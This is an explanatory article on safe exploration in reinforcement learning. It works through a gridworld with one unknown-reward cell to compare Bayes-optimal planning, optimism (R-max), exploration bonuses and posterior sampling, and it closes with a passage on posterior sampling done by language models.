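# Safe exploration when one reward is unknown: when a model-based learner should avoid a state and when it should check it

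## The problem of one state with an unknown reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number (the reward) that measures how good or bad the result was, and adjusts what it does next. Because the program gathers its own data, it has to enter unfamiliar situations, some of which may damage the machine it controls or hurt people nearby. Safe exploration is the study of how a learner can find out what it needs to know without causing such harm. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) list it among eight basic safety problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* and stress that safety constraints have to hold during the initial learning period as well as afterwards.

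In a small version of the problem, a learner has a complete map of its world and knows the reward of every state except one. That state may be good or bad. The learner can visit it to find out or avoid it permanently, and either choice may be a mistake.

### States, actions, policies and models

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function. A state is a situation the learner can be in, such as a position on a floor plan. At each step, the learner takes an action a in its current state s, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

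A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines it broadly, as a mapping from everything the learner has observed so far to a choice of action. When the learner knows the whole MDP, a rule based only on the present state does just as well. The broad definition matters when something is unknown. For example, "take the short route unless an earlier trip showed it to be bad" is a policy in the broad sense, but it can't be written as a rule based only on the learner's position.

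The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. Values satisfy an equation that refers to itself, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Tasks that end after a limited number of steps can use γ = 1, which means no discounting. A state's value is the best available combination of an immediate reward and the value of wherever the action leads. If every P and every r is known, a computer can solve these equations before the learner takes a step. But when one reward is missing, the value of every state whose best route might pass through the unknown state depends on that reward.

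Ghavamzadeh and colleagues divide reinforcement learning into model-free and model-based methods. A model-free learner improves its policy directly from experience, while a model-based learner uses its experience to build a model of how the world responds to its actions and then plans with that model. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also report some evidence that model-based learners get better results from less data, though researchers disagree on this. In the problem of one unknown reward, we assume the learner has a correct model of which state each action leads to, but the model doesn't include the unknown state's reward. With this model, the learner can work out beforehand which routes pass through the unknown state, how long each route is, and how to avoid the state permanently. A model-free learner could discover that a state lies on its route only by entering it.

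### A grid with one unknown cell

The following grid makes the choice concrete. A is the start, G the goal, # a wall, and the question mark the unknown cell.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
A  .  ?  .  G
```

The learner moves one cell at a time and receives a reward of −1 per step. Reaching the goal gives +10 and ends the trip, after which the learner starts again at A. It makes N trips in all. The direct route to the goal runs along the bottom row, takes 4 steps and passes through the unknown cell. The detour goes up two rows, across and down again, and takes 8 steps. The unknown cell gives +2 on every pass if it is good and −20 if it is bad. It never changes type, and one pass reveals which type it is. Leike and colleagues use similar rewards in their grids, with −1 per step and +50 at the goal, to encourage fast completion. They also leave out discounting.

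A trip by the detour is worth 10 − 8 = 2. A trip through a good cell is worth 10 − 4 + 2 = 8, and a trip through a bad cell is worth 10 − 4 − 20 = −14.

These sums measure harm and benefit on one scale, whereas much of the safety literature measures them separately. In the constrained MDP, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents as the foundation of the field, the environment returns separate cost signals, and the learner maximises reward while keeping the total of each cost under a limit. A single scale suits this problem better because the question is how much a possible harm should weigh against steps and rewards.

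Checking the unknown cell means entering it and learning its reward, while avoiding it means acting so as never to enter. Before its first visit, the learner has only a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible rewards before seeing any evidence. In the grid, the prior is a single number, p, the probability that the cell is bad, and one visit changes p to 0 or 1. More complicated rewards need more complicated priors. If a state gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random with an unknown frequency, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues recommend a Beta distribution, whose two parameters amount to a running count of each outcome. For rewards that can take any value, they suggest a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. In cases like these, a single visit reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

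### Two ways to be wrong

Regret, the usual measure of a learner's mistakes, is how much less the learner earns than it would have earned had it known the reward from the start. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) measures its algorithm's regret by comparing the policy used in each episode with the best policy under full knowledge and adding up the differences. In the grid, a learner that knew the reward from the start would earn 8N if the cell is good and 2N if it is bad.

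| Total over N trips | Good cell | Bad cell |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge from the start | 8N | 2N |
| Avoid on every trip | 2N | 2N |
| Check on the first trip, then take the better route | 8N | 2N − 16 |

A learner that avoids a good cell loses 6 points on every trip. It loses 4 to the extra steps of an unnecessary detour and 2 by missing the cell's reward. The loss recurs for as long as the learner avoids the cell, so over ten trips it earns 20 points instead of the 80 it could have earned. The learner never detects the loss, because each trip earns the 2 points it expected.

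A learner that checks a bad cell ends up 16 points worse off than if it had taken the detour, because it loses 20 points in the cell and saves only 4 points' worth of steps on the short route. It takes the detour from the second trip on, and over ten trips it ends with 4 points instead of the 20 it would have earned with full knowledge. The check requires no additional steps here because the cell lies on the way to the goal. If the cell were at the end of a side passage, the learner would waste steps walking there and back even if the cell turned out to be harmless but worthless. The learner in this example can also carry on after the harm, and the problem changes if no later action can repair it.

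Regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best plan under full knowledge. That plan enters a good cell on the first trip and never enters a bad one, so no policy can match it in both cases, and a learner can match it in one only by luck. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues make the general point that even the best possible plan under uncertainty tends to earn less than the best plan under full knowledge, because it may have to use some actions to gather information.

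A learner can average its regret over the prior, giving the good case weight 1 − p and the bad case weight p. The full-knowledge totals don't depend on what the learner does, so the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average total reward. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this equivalence for Bayesian reinforcement learning in general. Someone who cares most about the worst case may choose a different policy depending on whether they use regret or total reward, because a bad cell gives the lowest total reward, while a good cell wrongly avoided on enough trips gives the largest regret.

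### Unknown rewards and unknown dynamics

Most research on safe exploration deals with unknown dynamics, where the learner does not know what its actions will do, rather than with an unknown reward. In the island task of Leike and colleagues, for example, a robot has to reach a goal without touching the water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step the robot receives its distance to the nearest water cell, and it has to keep that number above zero even while it learns. The robot therefore has ample warning of the danger. Leike and colleagues say the task is difficult because a learner new to its environment cannot predict the consequences of its actions.

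Physical machines motivate much of this work. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that many exploration algorithms favour rarely visited states, and that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much. Their workshop paper with the same title describes a robot helicopter that has observed an expert fly a manoeuvre a few times. It could improve by trying variations, but its model of how the aircraft responds is still rough, and crashes are expensive.

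*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) covers the opposite case from the unknown cell. The learner knows every reward in advance but does not know where its actions lead. A negative reward marks an action as dangerous, but an action without one can still be unsafe, because it can commit the learner to a dangerous action later. For example, a tightrope walker who loses balance may receive a reward of zero at that instant and fall a moment later.

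Recent papers mostly keep to this division. The algorithms in Wendl and colleagues' work and in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both explore under unknown dynamics. Bayesian work, which represents the learner's ignorance as a probability distribution, tends to do the same even when safety is not its subject. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, most model-based Bayesian research assumes a known reward function because dynamics are often hard to specify in advance, whereas knowledge of the task fixes the rewards. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) assume a known reward function throughout *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, though they add that their approach could extend to unknown ones. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) allows in principle for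 uncertainty about either dynamics or rewards, but then treats unknown transitions with the task given.

There are exceptions. *EUBRL* (2025) models uncertainty about transitions and rewards together, and *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) also allows for unknown rewards. The problem most similar to the unknown cell is probably the one in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), in which a rover does not know at first which actions are safe in which states and has to infer this from nearby states.

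Roderick and colleagues call it reasonable to assume known rewards in many real problems because engineers write the reward functions. Even with a known function, the reward in a particular place can be unknown. An engineer can set the penalty for a broken wheel in advance without knowing whether the floor behind a particular door breaks wheels. A robot with an accurate floor plan but no information about that floor therefore faces an unknown reward.

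Mathematically, not knowing a reward differs little from not knowing a transition. We could replace the unknown cell with two cells, one with a reward of +2 and the other with a reward of −20, without telling the learner which one the step from the left leads to. The rewards would then be known and a transition unknown. This helps explain why Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say that the standard Bayesian framework extends readily to unknown rewards.

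A learner with a correct model can always avoid the cell, because it knows every route that misses the cell and where each step will lead. When the dynamics are unknown, a learner may enter a dangerous state while trying to avoid it. Unknown dynamics can also make the computation harder. In Moldovan and Abbeel's formulation, safe exploration is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases efficiently) even when only the transitions are uncertain. If the transitions are known, the problem reduces to a linear program, which computers solve quickly. However, the linear program averages over the possible rewards for a policy that looks only at the current state, so it does not cover a learner that changes its route after seeing the cell's reward.

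Song and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of risk. In safe exploration, as they describe it, the risk belongs to the environment, where certain actions have bad outcomes. The risk they study comes from scarce data and shrinks as data accumulate. The unknown cell has elements of both. The uncertainty is entirely the learner's, and one pass through the cell ends it, but if the cell is bad, that pass does 20 points of harm that learning the reward cannot undo.

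### Four rules for the choice

The learner can use one of four rules to decide whether to check the unseen cell or avoid it. It can weigh the odds by computing every policy's expected total reward under its prior, including the benefit of what it would learn on the way, and following the best policy. It can assume the best, planning as if the cell's reward were as high as possible until a visit shows otherwise. It can assume the worst, planning as if the reward were as low as is plausible and entering only if doing so still looks worthwhile or if evidence from elsewhere shows that the cell is safe. Or it can find out without entering, by giving up some reward to ask a question or make a distant observation that reveals the cell's reward before it picks a route.

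## Weighing both outcomes by their probability

A learner that weighs outcomes by their probability uses its prior to average each policy's total reward, then follows the policy with the highest average. In a 2012 book chapter, Nikos Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh, Pascal Poupart and colleagues trace this approach to Richard Bellman's 1950s work on bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the 1960s, operations researchers extended it to problems with many states and unknown transitions and rewards.

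If the prior is right, no other policy can earn more on average than this rule. The calculation takes into account the probability of harm, the size of the possible gain and loss, and the number of trips still to come. A learner that assumes the best behaves the same way whether 1% or 99% of such cells are bad.

### The threshold for checking

Over N trips in the grid, avoiding the cell earns 2N, while checking it on the first trip earns 8N if it is good and 2N − 16 if it is bad. Checking has the higher average when

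(1 − p) · 8N + p · (2N − 16) > 2N

Subtracting 2N from both sides gives

(1 − p) · 6N > 16p

The left side is the probability that the cell is good times the 6 points that the learner then gains on each of N trips. The right side is the probability that the cell is bad times the 16 points that the learner loses on the first trip. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p < 6N / (6N + 16)

For a single trip, the learner should check only if p is below 0.27. For ten trips the threshold is 0.79, and for a hundred it is 0.97. In terms of odds, the learner should check if p / (1 − p) is less than 6N / 16. For ten trips this limit is 3.75, so a check is worthwhile even if the cell is three times as likely to be bad as good.

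The threshold also depends on the size of the possible loss. If a bad cell gave −200 instead of −20, the first visit would leave the learner 196 points worse off than taking the detour would, and the threshold for ten trips would fall from 0.79 to 0.23.

### Why more trips favour a check

The threshold rises with N because the learner suffers the harm at most once but can use what it learned on every later trip. Suppose p is 0.5 and the learner will make ten trips. On the first trip, the short route is equally likely to be worth 8 or −14, so it averages −3, which is 5 points less than the detour's 2. On each of the other nine trips, the learner has an even chance of earning 6 extra points, which adds 27 points on average. Checking earns an average of 20 − 5 + 27 = 42 points, compared with 20 for avoiding.

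If a check is worth making, the learner should make it on the first trip. Each trip of delay gives up 6 points if the cell is good and saves nothing if it is bad, since the visit will do the same harm later. Taking the detour also provides no information about the cell that could justify waiting. For the same reason, a learner that rightly avoids the cell on one trip should avoid it on every later trip, because its probabilities will be the same and it will have fewer trips left in which to use the answer. This is a known property of the one-armed bandit, a repeated choice between an option with a known payout and one with an unknown payout, where the known option remains the better choice once it becomes so.

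The number of remaining trips also matters in more complicated problems. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) note in *VariBAD* that the best balance between gathering information and using it depends heavily on how much time the learner has left.

As Amin and colleagues explain, a Bayesian learner values a reduction in uncertainty only for the future reward it may bring. If the better of the cell's two possible rewards were −5 instead of +2, for example, the short route would be worth at most 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, which is less than the detour's 2. The learner would still be uncertain about the cell, but it should never check, because learning the reward could not change its route.

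### A side cell that can only waste steps

The unknown cell in the grid can do harm. To consider wasted steps without the risk of harm, suppose that the short route is safe and that an unknown cell lies at the end of a side passage, two steps in and two steps back. If the cell is good, it gives a reward of +10 on the first visit of each trip. Otherwise it gives no reward, and p is now the probability of that outcome.

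A visit to a good side cell gains 10 − 4 = 6 points per trip. A visit to a worthless one loses 4 points, and the learner makes that mistake only once. Checking is better when (1 − p) · 6N > 4p, which gives

p < 6N / (6N + 4)

| Number of trips | Threshold for the cell that may do harm | Threshold for the side cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

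A good cell adds 6 points per trip in both examples, so the thresholds differ only because a bad visit loses 16 points in one and 4 in the other. The gap between the thresholds is large for a single trip and nearly disappears over a hundred, because the gains from a good cell accumulate with each trip.

Zintgraf and colleagues give a larger example of a search that can waste steps but do no harm. Their learner starts in the corner of a grid and has to find a goal that may be in any cell of a marked area. A Bayes-optimal learner searches the possible cells systematically, ruling out each one it finds empty. In posterior sampling, the learner instead picks one possible goal position at random according to its current probabilities, walks straight there, and picks again if the goal is elsewhere. It wastes steps by returning to cells it has already seen. Averaged over all possible goal positions,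 the Bayes-optimal learner did as well from its second 15-step episode as a learner that knew the goal's location from the start. Posterior sampling needed six episodes to do as well.

### The effect of discounting

Discounting lowers the threshold because the benefits of a check come on later trips, which now count for less, while the harm comes on the first trip, which keeps its full weight. Suppose each trip counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, with no discounting within a trip. A hundred trips then have a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is almost exactly 10. The threshold for the cell that may do harm falls from 0.97 to 0.79, the same as for ten trips without discounting.

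With this discount factor, the threshold never rises above 0.79, however many trips the learner makes, whereas without discounting it approaches 1 as the number of trips grows. The same calculation applies to a learner that doesn't discount but faces a one-in-ten chance after each trip that its work will end, since it makes ten trips on average.

### Belief states and the Bayes-adaptive MDP

We could solve the grid by comparing a few totals because only a few policies were worth considering. A larger problem, with several unknown rewards or evidence that arrives gradually, needs a general method. The standard one is to treat the learner's information as part of its state.

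A belief state is the learner's position together with its current probabilities for everything unknown. We can write it as (s, b), where s is the position and b is the belief, which in the grid is the probability that the cell is bad. A learner at the start that has never entered the cell is in the belief state (A, p). After it passes through the cell once and returns to the start, it is in (A, 0) if the cell was good or (A, 1) if it was bad. The best route may differ between these three belief states even though the position is the same.

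A Bayes-adaptive MDP is an MDP whose states are these belief states. Poupart (2022) claims in the course slides *Lecture 11a* that the learner knows the model of this larger problem completely. It doesn't know the cell's reward, but it knows how likely each possible reward is under its current belief. It can also use Bayes' theorem to work out what it would believe after seeing each one. The learner can therefore plan for every possible reward before it takes a step.

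When the transitions are known and a reward is unknown, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = max over a of Σ Pr(r | s, a, b) · [ r + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′, b′) ]

The outer sum runs over the possible rewards r, and the inner sum over the possible next states s′. Pr(r | s, a, b) is the probability of receiving r under the current belief. The learner computes the new belief b′ using Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the current probability of each possibility by the probability of the observed reward under that possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A reward of +2 is certain if the cell is good and impossible if it is bad, so b′ is 0 after the learner sees +2.

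The ordinary Bellman equation uses one known reward for each action. Here the learner averages over the possible rewards. The reward it sees affects the value of what comes next through the updated belief b′, so the equation includes the value of information. A policy that maximises V(s, b) in every belief state is Bayes-optimal. Poupart calls the choice between collecting reward now and gathering information the "wrong question", because the learner's only objective is the highest expected total reward, and a visit that gathers information counts towards it like any other action.

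A learner that ignores how its belief will change may never check the unknown state. *EUBRL* describes a common shortcut called the mean MDP, which replaces each unknown reward with its current average and holds the belief fixed during planning. In the grid, the cell's average reward is 2 − 22p, so the short route looks better than the detour only if p is below 0.27, regardless of the number of trips. Otherwise the learner takes the detour, which provides no new evidence, so it will make the same choice even if it plans again after every trip. *EUBRL* calls the mean MDP simple yet effective, and it is much easier to solve than the full problem, but at p = 0.5 and N = 10 it would earn 20 points, while the Bayes-optimal policy averages 42.

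### Solving the grid for two trips

With two trips, we can solve the Bayes-adaptive MDP by hand and check the result against the threshold formula. The learner learns something new only by entering the cell, so we can treat each trip as a single choice between the short route and the detour. Let V₁(b) be the best expected total with one trip left and V₂(b) the best with two, both measured at the start of a trip. There is no discounting.

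We start with the last trip and work backwards. If the learner knows that the cell is good, it takes the short route, so V₁(0) = 8. If it knows that the cell is bad, it takes the detour, so V₁(1) = 2. If it still has only its prior, it chooses between 2 points from the detour and an average of 8(1 − p) − 14p from the short route:

V₁(p) = max of [ 2, 8 − 22p ]

The two options are equal at p = 6/22, or 0.27, which is the threshold for one trip.

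With two trips left and only the prior to go on, the learner can check now. If the cell is good, it earns 8 and then V₁(0). If the cell is bad, it earns −14 and then V₁(1). The average is

(1 − p) · (8 + 8) + p · (−14 + 2) = 16 − 28p

Or it can take the detour now, earn 2, and face the last trip with the same belief:

2 + V₁(p) = max of [ 4, 10 − 22p ]

In the equation, 4 is the value of taking the detour twice, and 10 − 22p is the value of postponing the check until the second trip. Checking now beats two detours if 16 − 28p > 4, which means p < 12/28, or about 0.43. The formula 6N / (6N + 16) gives the same number for N = 2. Checking now also beats checking later whenever p is less than 1, so a worthwhile check should come first.

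At p = 0.35, a learner should take the detour if it has one trip and check the cell if it has two. The short route averages 0.3 points on the first trip, 1.7 less than the detour's 2. But checking also gives the learner a 65% chance of earning 6 extra points on the second trip, which adds 3.9 on average. Checking therefore averages 6.2 points over two trips, compared with 4 for taking the detour twice.

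### From unknown transitions to unknown rewards

The standard definition of the Bayes-adaptive MDP covers unknown transitions. In the survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, the learner keeps a count for each combination of state, action and next state, and uses the counts as its belief. Suppose its counts for moving right from some cell are 8 for reaching the next cell and 2 for slipping and staying put. It predicts success with probability 8/10. If the next attempt succeeds, the first count rises to 9 and the prediction to 9/11. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the position and the counts together a hyper-state, which is another name for a belief state. The reward for each action is known and doesn't depend on the counts.

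A learner with unknown transitions can also benefit from giving up some reward early. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver on a race track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver begins by accelerating and braking a few times to learn how the car grips, even though this makes the first race slower.

To cover unknown rewards, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues add the parameters of the reward distribution to the hyper-state. The learner updates its belief about transitions from the states it reaches and its belief about rewards from the rewards it receives. If the transitions are known, as in the grid, the learner doesn't need transition counts and keeps only its belief about the reward. The extension requires no new principle, but the designer has to choose a suitable prior. For a reward that takes one of several fixed values at random, Ghavamzadeh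 and colleagues suggest a Dirichlet distribution, with a count for each value like the counts the learner above kept for next states.

The choice of prior affects how much the learner can learn from one visit. So far we have assumed that the unknown cell has a fixed type. Suppose instead that it gives −20 on some passes and +2 on others, at random with an unknown frequency, and that the learner begins with a count of 1 for each. The probability of harm on the next pass is then 1/2. It falls to 1/3 after one harmless pass and to 1/4 after two. Another pass is worthwhile for its immediate reward alone only when this probability is below 0.27, which takes two harmless passes. Before then, the learner can justify entering only by what it may gain on later trips. The best policy is to enter while the results are good enough, given the number of trips left, and then switch permanently to the detour.

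Zintgraf and colleagues point out that the unknown transitions and rewards in a Bayes-adaptive MDP stay constant throughout the task. If the cell could change type between trips, what the learner found out would go out of date, and it would gain less from a check than the formulas here suggest.

### What the rule assumes

The Bayesian rule balances gathering and using information best only if the prior is accurate and the computation is exact. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in their chapter with Vlassis and Poupart, say this is rarely the case in practice. A good prior can still be very useful because, as the same chapter notes, knowledge of the task can help a learner avoid catastrophes that it would otherwise have to discover through repeated trials. For example, if engineers have inspected twenty similar floors and found that six of them damage wheels, they can reasonably set p to 0.3.

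Small errors in p often make no difference. With ten trips, a learner that estimates p at 0.5 makes the same choice as one that estimates it at 0.7. Errors that cross the threshold can lose the learner many points. If 50% of such cells are bad but the learner estimates 90%, it avoids the cell and gives up an average of 22 points over ten trips. If 95% are bad but it estimates 50%, it checks the cell and scores about 12 points less on average than if it had avoided it. In the second case the visit at least corrects the estimate, whereas a learner that avoids the cell keeps its mistaken prior.

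Even an accurate prior guarantees good performance only on average. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) applies a stricter standard, under which an algorithm has to do well in every possible case, to learners that try several options and then name the best. It finds that the Bayes-optimal algorithm falls short of this standard. If early results happen to make an option look worse than it is, the algorithm tries that option less often and so has less chance to correct the underestimate.

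The rule also assumes that harm and reward can be measured on the same scale and that only the average matters. At p = 0.75 and N = 10, checking averages 23 points and avoiding earns 20, so the learner should check under this rule. Yet three times out of four, it will find a bad cell and finish with 4 points. And because the threshold approaches 1 as N grows, any fixed harm becomes acceptable if the learner makes enough trips. This may be reasonable for a scratched wheel but is much harder to defend if the harm is an injury to a bystander and the benefit is a shorter walk. The calculation changes if the harm permanently prevents later trips, because the loss then grows with N too.

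A designer who rejects the common scale can still use belief states. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, the learner maximises the probability of satisfying a specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time. If the specification for the grid required the learner to reach the goal without ever entering a harmful cell, the detour would satisfy it with certainty. The learner would then never check the unknown cell, however small p was and however many trips it had to make.

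Finally, the policy has to be computable. The grid has 12 open cells and three possible beliefs, so it has at most 36 belief states for each number of remaining trips, and we could solve it by hand. Larger problems are much harder because each additional unknown cell of this kind triples the number of possible beliefs. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) describes both tracking the belief and planning with it as typically intractable.

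## Assuming the unknown state is good until it has been seen

An optimistic learner plans as if an unseen reward were as high as it could be, and corrects its estimate once it has seen the real reward. In the grid, it assumes the unknown cell gives +2, so it always checks the cell on its first trip.

This learner needs no prior, only the highest reward the cell could give. Its regret never exceeds 16 points, however many trips it makes. A learner that weighs the odds has no such limit, because if its p is too high, it will avoid a good cell on every trip and will have lost more than 16 points by the third.

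An optimistic learner doesn't enter every unknown state. If the cell could give at most −5, it would take the detour, as would a learner that weighs the odds.

### The R-max algorithm

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) turned this idea into *R-max*, an algorithm for a learner that starts without knowing any rewards or transitions. Many earlier programs had used optimism, but textbooks treated it as a handy trick, and Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to justify it formally. They wrote the algorithm for two-player games, which include MDPs as the special case where the opponent has only one action.

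The learner marks every pair of a state and an action as known or unknown, and all of them start as unknown. It then repeats four steps:

1. It fills the gaps in its model. Each unknown pair gets the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where every action gives Rmax again.
2. It computes the plan with the highest total reward over the next T steps in this partly imaginary model. T is roughly the time the best policy needs to reach its long-run average reward.
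3. It follows the plan for T steps, or until a pair becomes known.
4. It records what happened. The first time it tries a pair, it writes the observed reward into the model. After K tries, it also replaces the imaginary move with the frequencies it has observed and marks the pair as known.

In the grid, the learner already knows the transitions, and one pass reveals the cell's reward. K is therefore 1, and R-max checks the cell on the first trip.

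### Why R-max either earns well or learns something

In R-max, the learner plans with a model that differs from the real world only at unknown pairs, where the imaginary rewards are never lower than the real ones. The best plan in the model is therefore predicted to earn at least as much as the best plan in the real world would. If the learner's plan never reaches an unknown pair, it earns the predicted amount, so it does at least as well as the best real plan.

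If the plan may reach an unknown pair, the learner can earn less than predicted, but its average reward per step falls short by at most Rmax times the probability of reaching such a pair. So for any margin α, either the learner's average reward over the next T steps is within α of the best possible, or the learner has a probability of at least α / Rmax of trying an unknown pair in those steps. For example, if Rmax = 10 and α = 1, a learner that falls more than 1 point per step short of the best has at least a 10% chance of trying an unknown pair.

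The learner doesn't know in advance whether it is earning well or exploring, but it doesn't need to, because it can explore only a limited number of times. With S states and k actions there are S · k state-action pairs, and each needs K tries to become known, so the learner tries unknown pairs at most S · k · K times. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-max comes within 2ε of the best average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in S, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. "Polynomial" means that doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by at most some fixed factor, whereas in an exponential bound each additional state could do that.

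The bound can still be enormous. K is at least (4 · S · T · Rmax / ε)³, which is about 57 billion tries of each pair even for a world as small as the grid, with 12 states, T = 8, Rmax = 10 and ε = 1. Most of these tries are needed to estimate transition probabilities. If every action always has the same result, one try is enough, and *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a bound of S · A · T steps, where A is the number of actions and T the length of an episode. Every episode either tries a new pair or is already optimal, so a learner that began with no knowledge of the grid would make at most 12 · 4 = 48 imperfect trips.

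Later work usually counts mistakes directly. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a definition by Sham Kakade, in which an algorithm's sample complexity is the number of steps at which its policy is worth more than ε less than the best one. With discounting, the best bound for R-max that *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) could cite is, apart from logarithmic factors,

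S² · A / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁶)

Halving ε multiplies this by 8, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. Every step that falls short by more than ε adds one to the count, whether the shortfall is slightly more than ε or a thousand times as much.

The R-max guarantee also assumes that the learner recognises each state it reaches, sees the reward after each action, and knows Rmax in advance, although Brafman and Tennenholtz think they could remove the last assumption. They consider their results interesting mainly for worlds in which the learner can get from any state to any other.

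They explain the last condition with a learner whose first action, if wrong, takes it to a state of very low value. Nobody could expect an algorithm to choose correctly without prior knowledge, so they judge a policy by what it earns from the worst starting state. A learner caught in a trap can therefore satisfy the guarantee by doing as well as possible inside it. Under some further conditions, a theorem shows that any sufficiently thorough explorer in a world with traps is eventually destroyed.

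### Exploration bonuses

R-max keeps the imaginary move for an unknown pair until the K-th try and then drops it all at once. An exploration bonus makes the change gradual. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe an algorithm by Strehl and Littman called MBIE-EB, which plans with the following reward for each pair:

average observed reward + β / √n

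Here n is the number of times the learner has tried the pair, and β sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus falls to half its initial size after 4 tries and to a tenth after 100. Kazemipour and colleagues give untried pairs an optimistic starting value, so an unvisited state looks as attractive as it would under R-max.

Bonuses are useful when one visit isn't enough to estimate a state's average reward. Suppose the unknown cell gives −20 on some passes and +2 on others. The short route is better than the detour if the cell's average reward is above −4. With β = 20, a learner that receives −20 on its first pass plans with −20 + 20 = 0 and tries the cell again. If it receives −20 a second time, it plans with −20 + 14 = −6 and takes the detour. With β = 10, it would have taken the detour after the first pass.

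If the cell's type is fixed, the learner would lose another 16 points on the second pass and learn nothing new. A designer who knows that the reward is fixed should therefore remove the bonus after one visit.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling uses a prior but skips the Bayes-optimal calculation. The learner draws one hypothesis at the start of each trip, acts as if it were true, and updates its probabilities afterwards. In the earlier search example, this meant walking straight to a guessed goal position. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) attributes the method's use in reinforcement learning to Strens in 2000, and the underlying idea to a 1933 paper by Thompson.

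In the grid, the learner draws "good" with probability 1 − p, takes the short route, and learns what the cell is. With probability p, it draws "bad" and takes the detour. The detour provides no evidence, so the learner draws again on the next trip with the same probabilities. The average number of detours before the first check is

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

Each of these detours loses 6 points if the cell is good. The learner delays the check by an average of one trip at p = 0.5 and nine trips at p = 0.9, where the average loss is 54 points. As before, the delay has no benefit.

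Over a limited number of trips, we can compute the average regret exactly. If the cell is good, the learner is still taking the detour on trip i with probability pⁱ. If the cell is bad, the learner loses 16 points unless it draws "bad" on all N trips, which has probability pᴺ. Weighting the good case by 1 − p and the bad case by p gives

6p · (1 − pᴺ) + 16p · (1 − pᴺ) = 22p · (1 − pᴺ)

The optimist's average regret is 16p, because it loses 16 points whenever the cell is bad. The table gives the average total reward over ten trips.

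| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the odds | 72.4 | 42.0 | 20.0 |
| Optimism | 72.4 | 42.0 | 7.8 |
| Posterior sampling | 71.8 | 39.0 | 14.6 |
| Always avoid | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Optimism matches the Bayes-optimal policy whenever a check is worthwhile, which for ten trips means p below 0.79. Posterior sampling does slightly worse in that range. It does better than optimism when p is above about 0.88, because it may never check the cell. But it still checks a cell that is 95% likely to be bad about 40% of the time, while the Bayes-optimal policy never does.

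With posterior sampling, the learner only has to solve an ordinary MDP for each trip, using the hypothesis it drew to fill in every gap. Optimism also requires solving only an ordinary MDP, so both methods can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy with little computation. According to Arumugam and Griffiths, posterior sampling also has proven limits on its regret, averaged over the prior, in small worlds and some larger ones. They point out that the proofs assume that the prior includes the true world.

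### Posterior sampling with language models

Posterior sampling is hard to carry out outside small worlds because the program has to represent its uncertainty about everything and draw complete hypotheses from it. Arumugam and Griffiths (ICLR 2026) used large language models for these tasks. Their learner's belief is a written description of what is known and how uncertain the rest is. They use one model to draw a hypothesis from this description, a second to choose the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true, and a third to rewrite the description after each episode. They do not prompt any of the three to explore.

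The first experiment was a bandit problem in which one option gave a reward 60% of the time and each of four others 40%. Over 100 rounds, the language-model version had lower regret than standard posterior sampling, but only at a setting that made it draw hypotheses more randomly. With less randomness, it often drew whichever hypothesis favoured the option that had done best so far, and it hardly explored.

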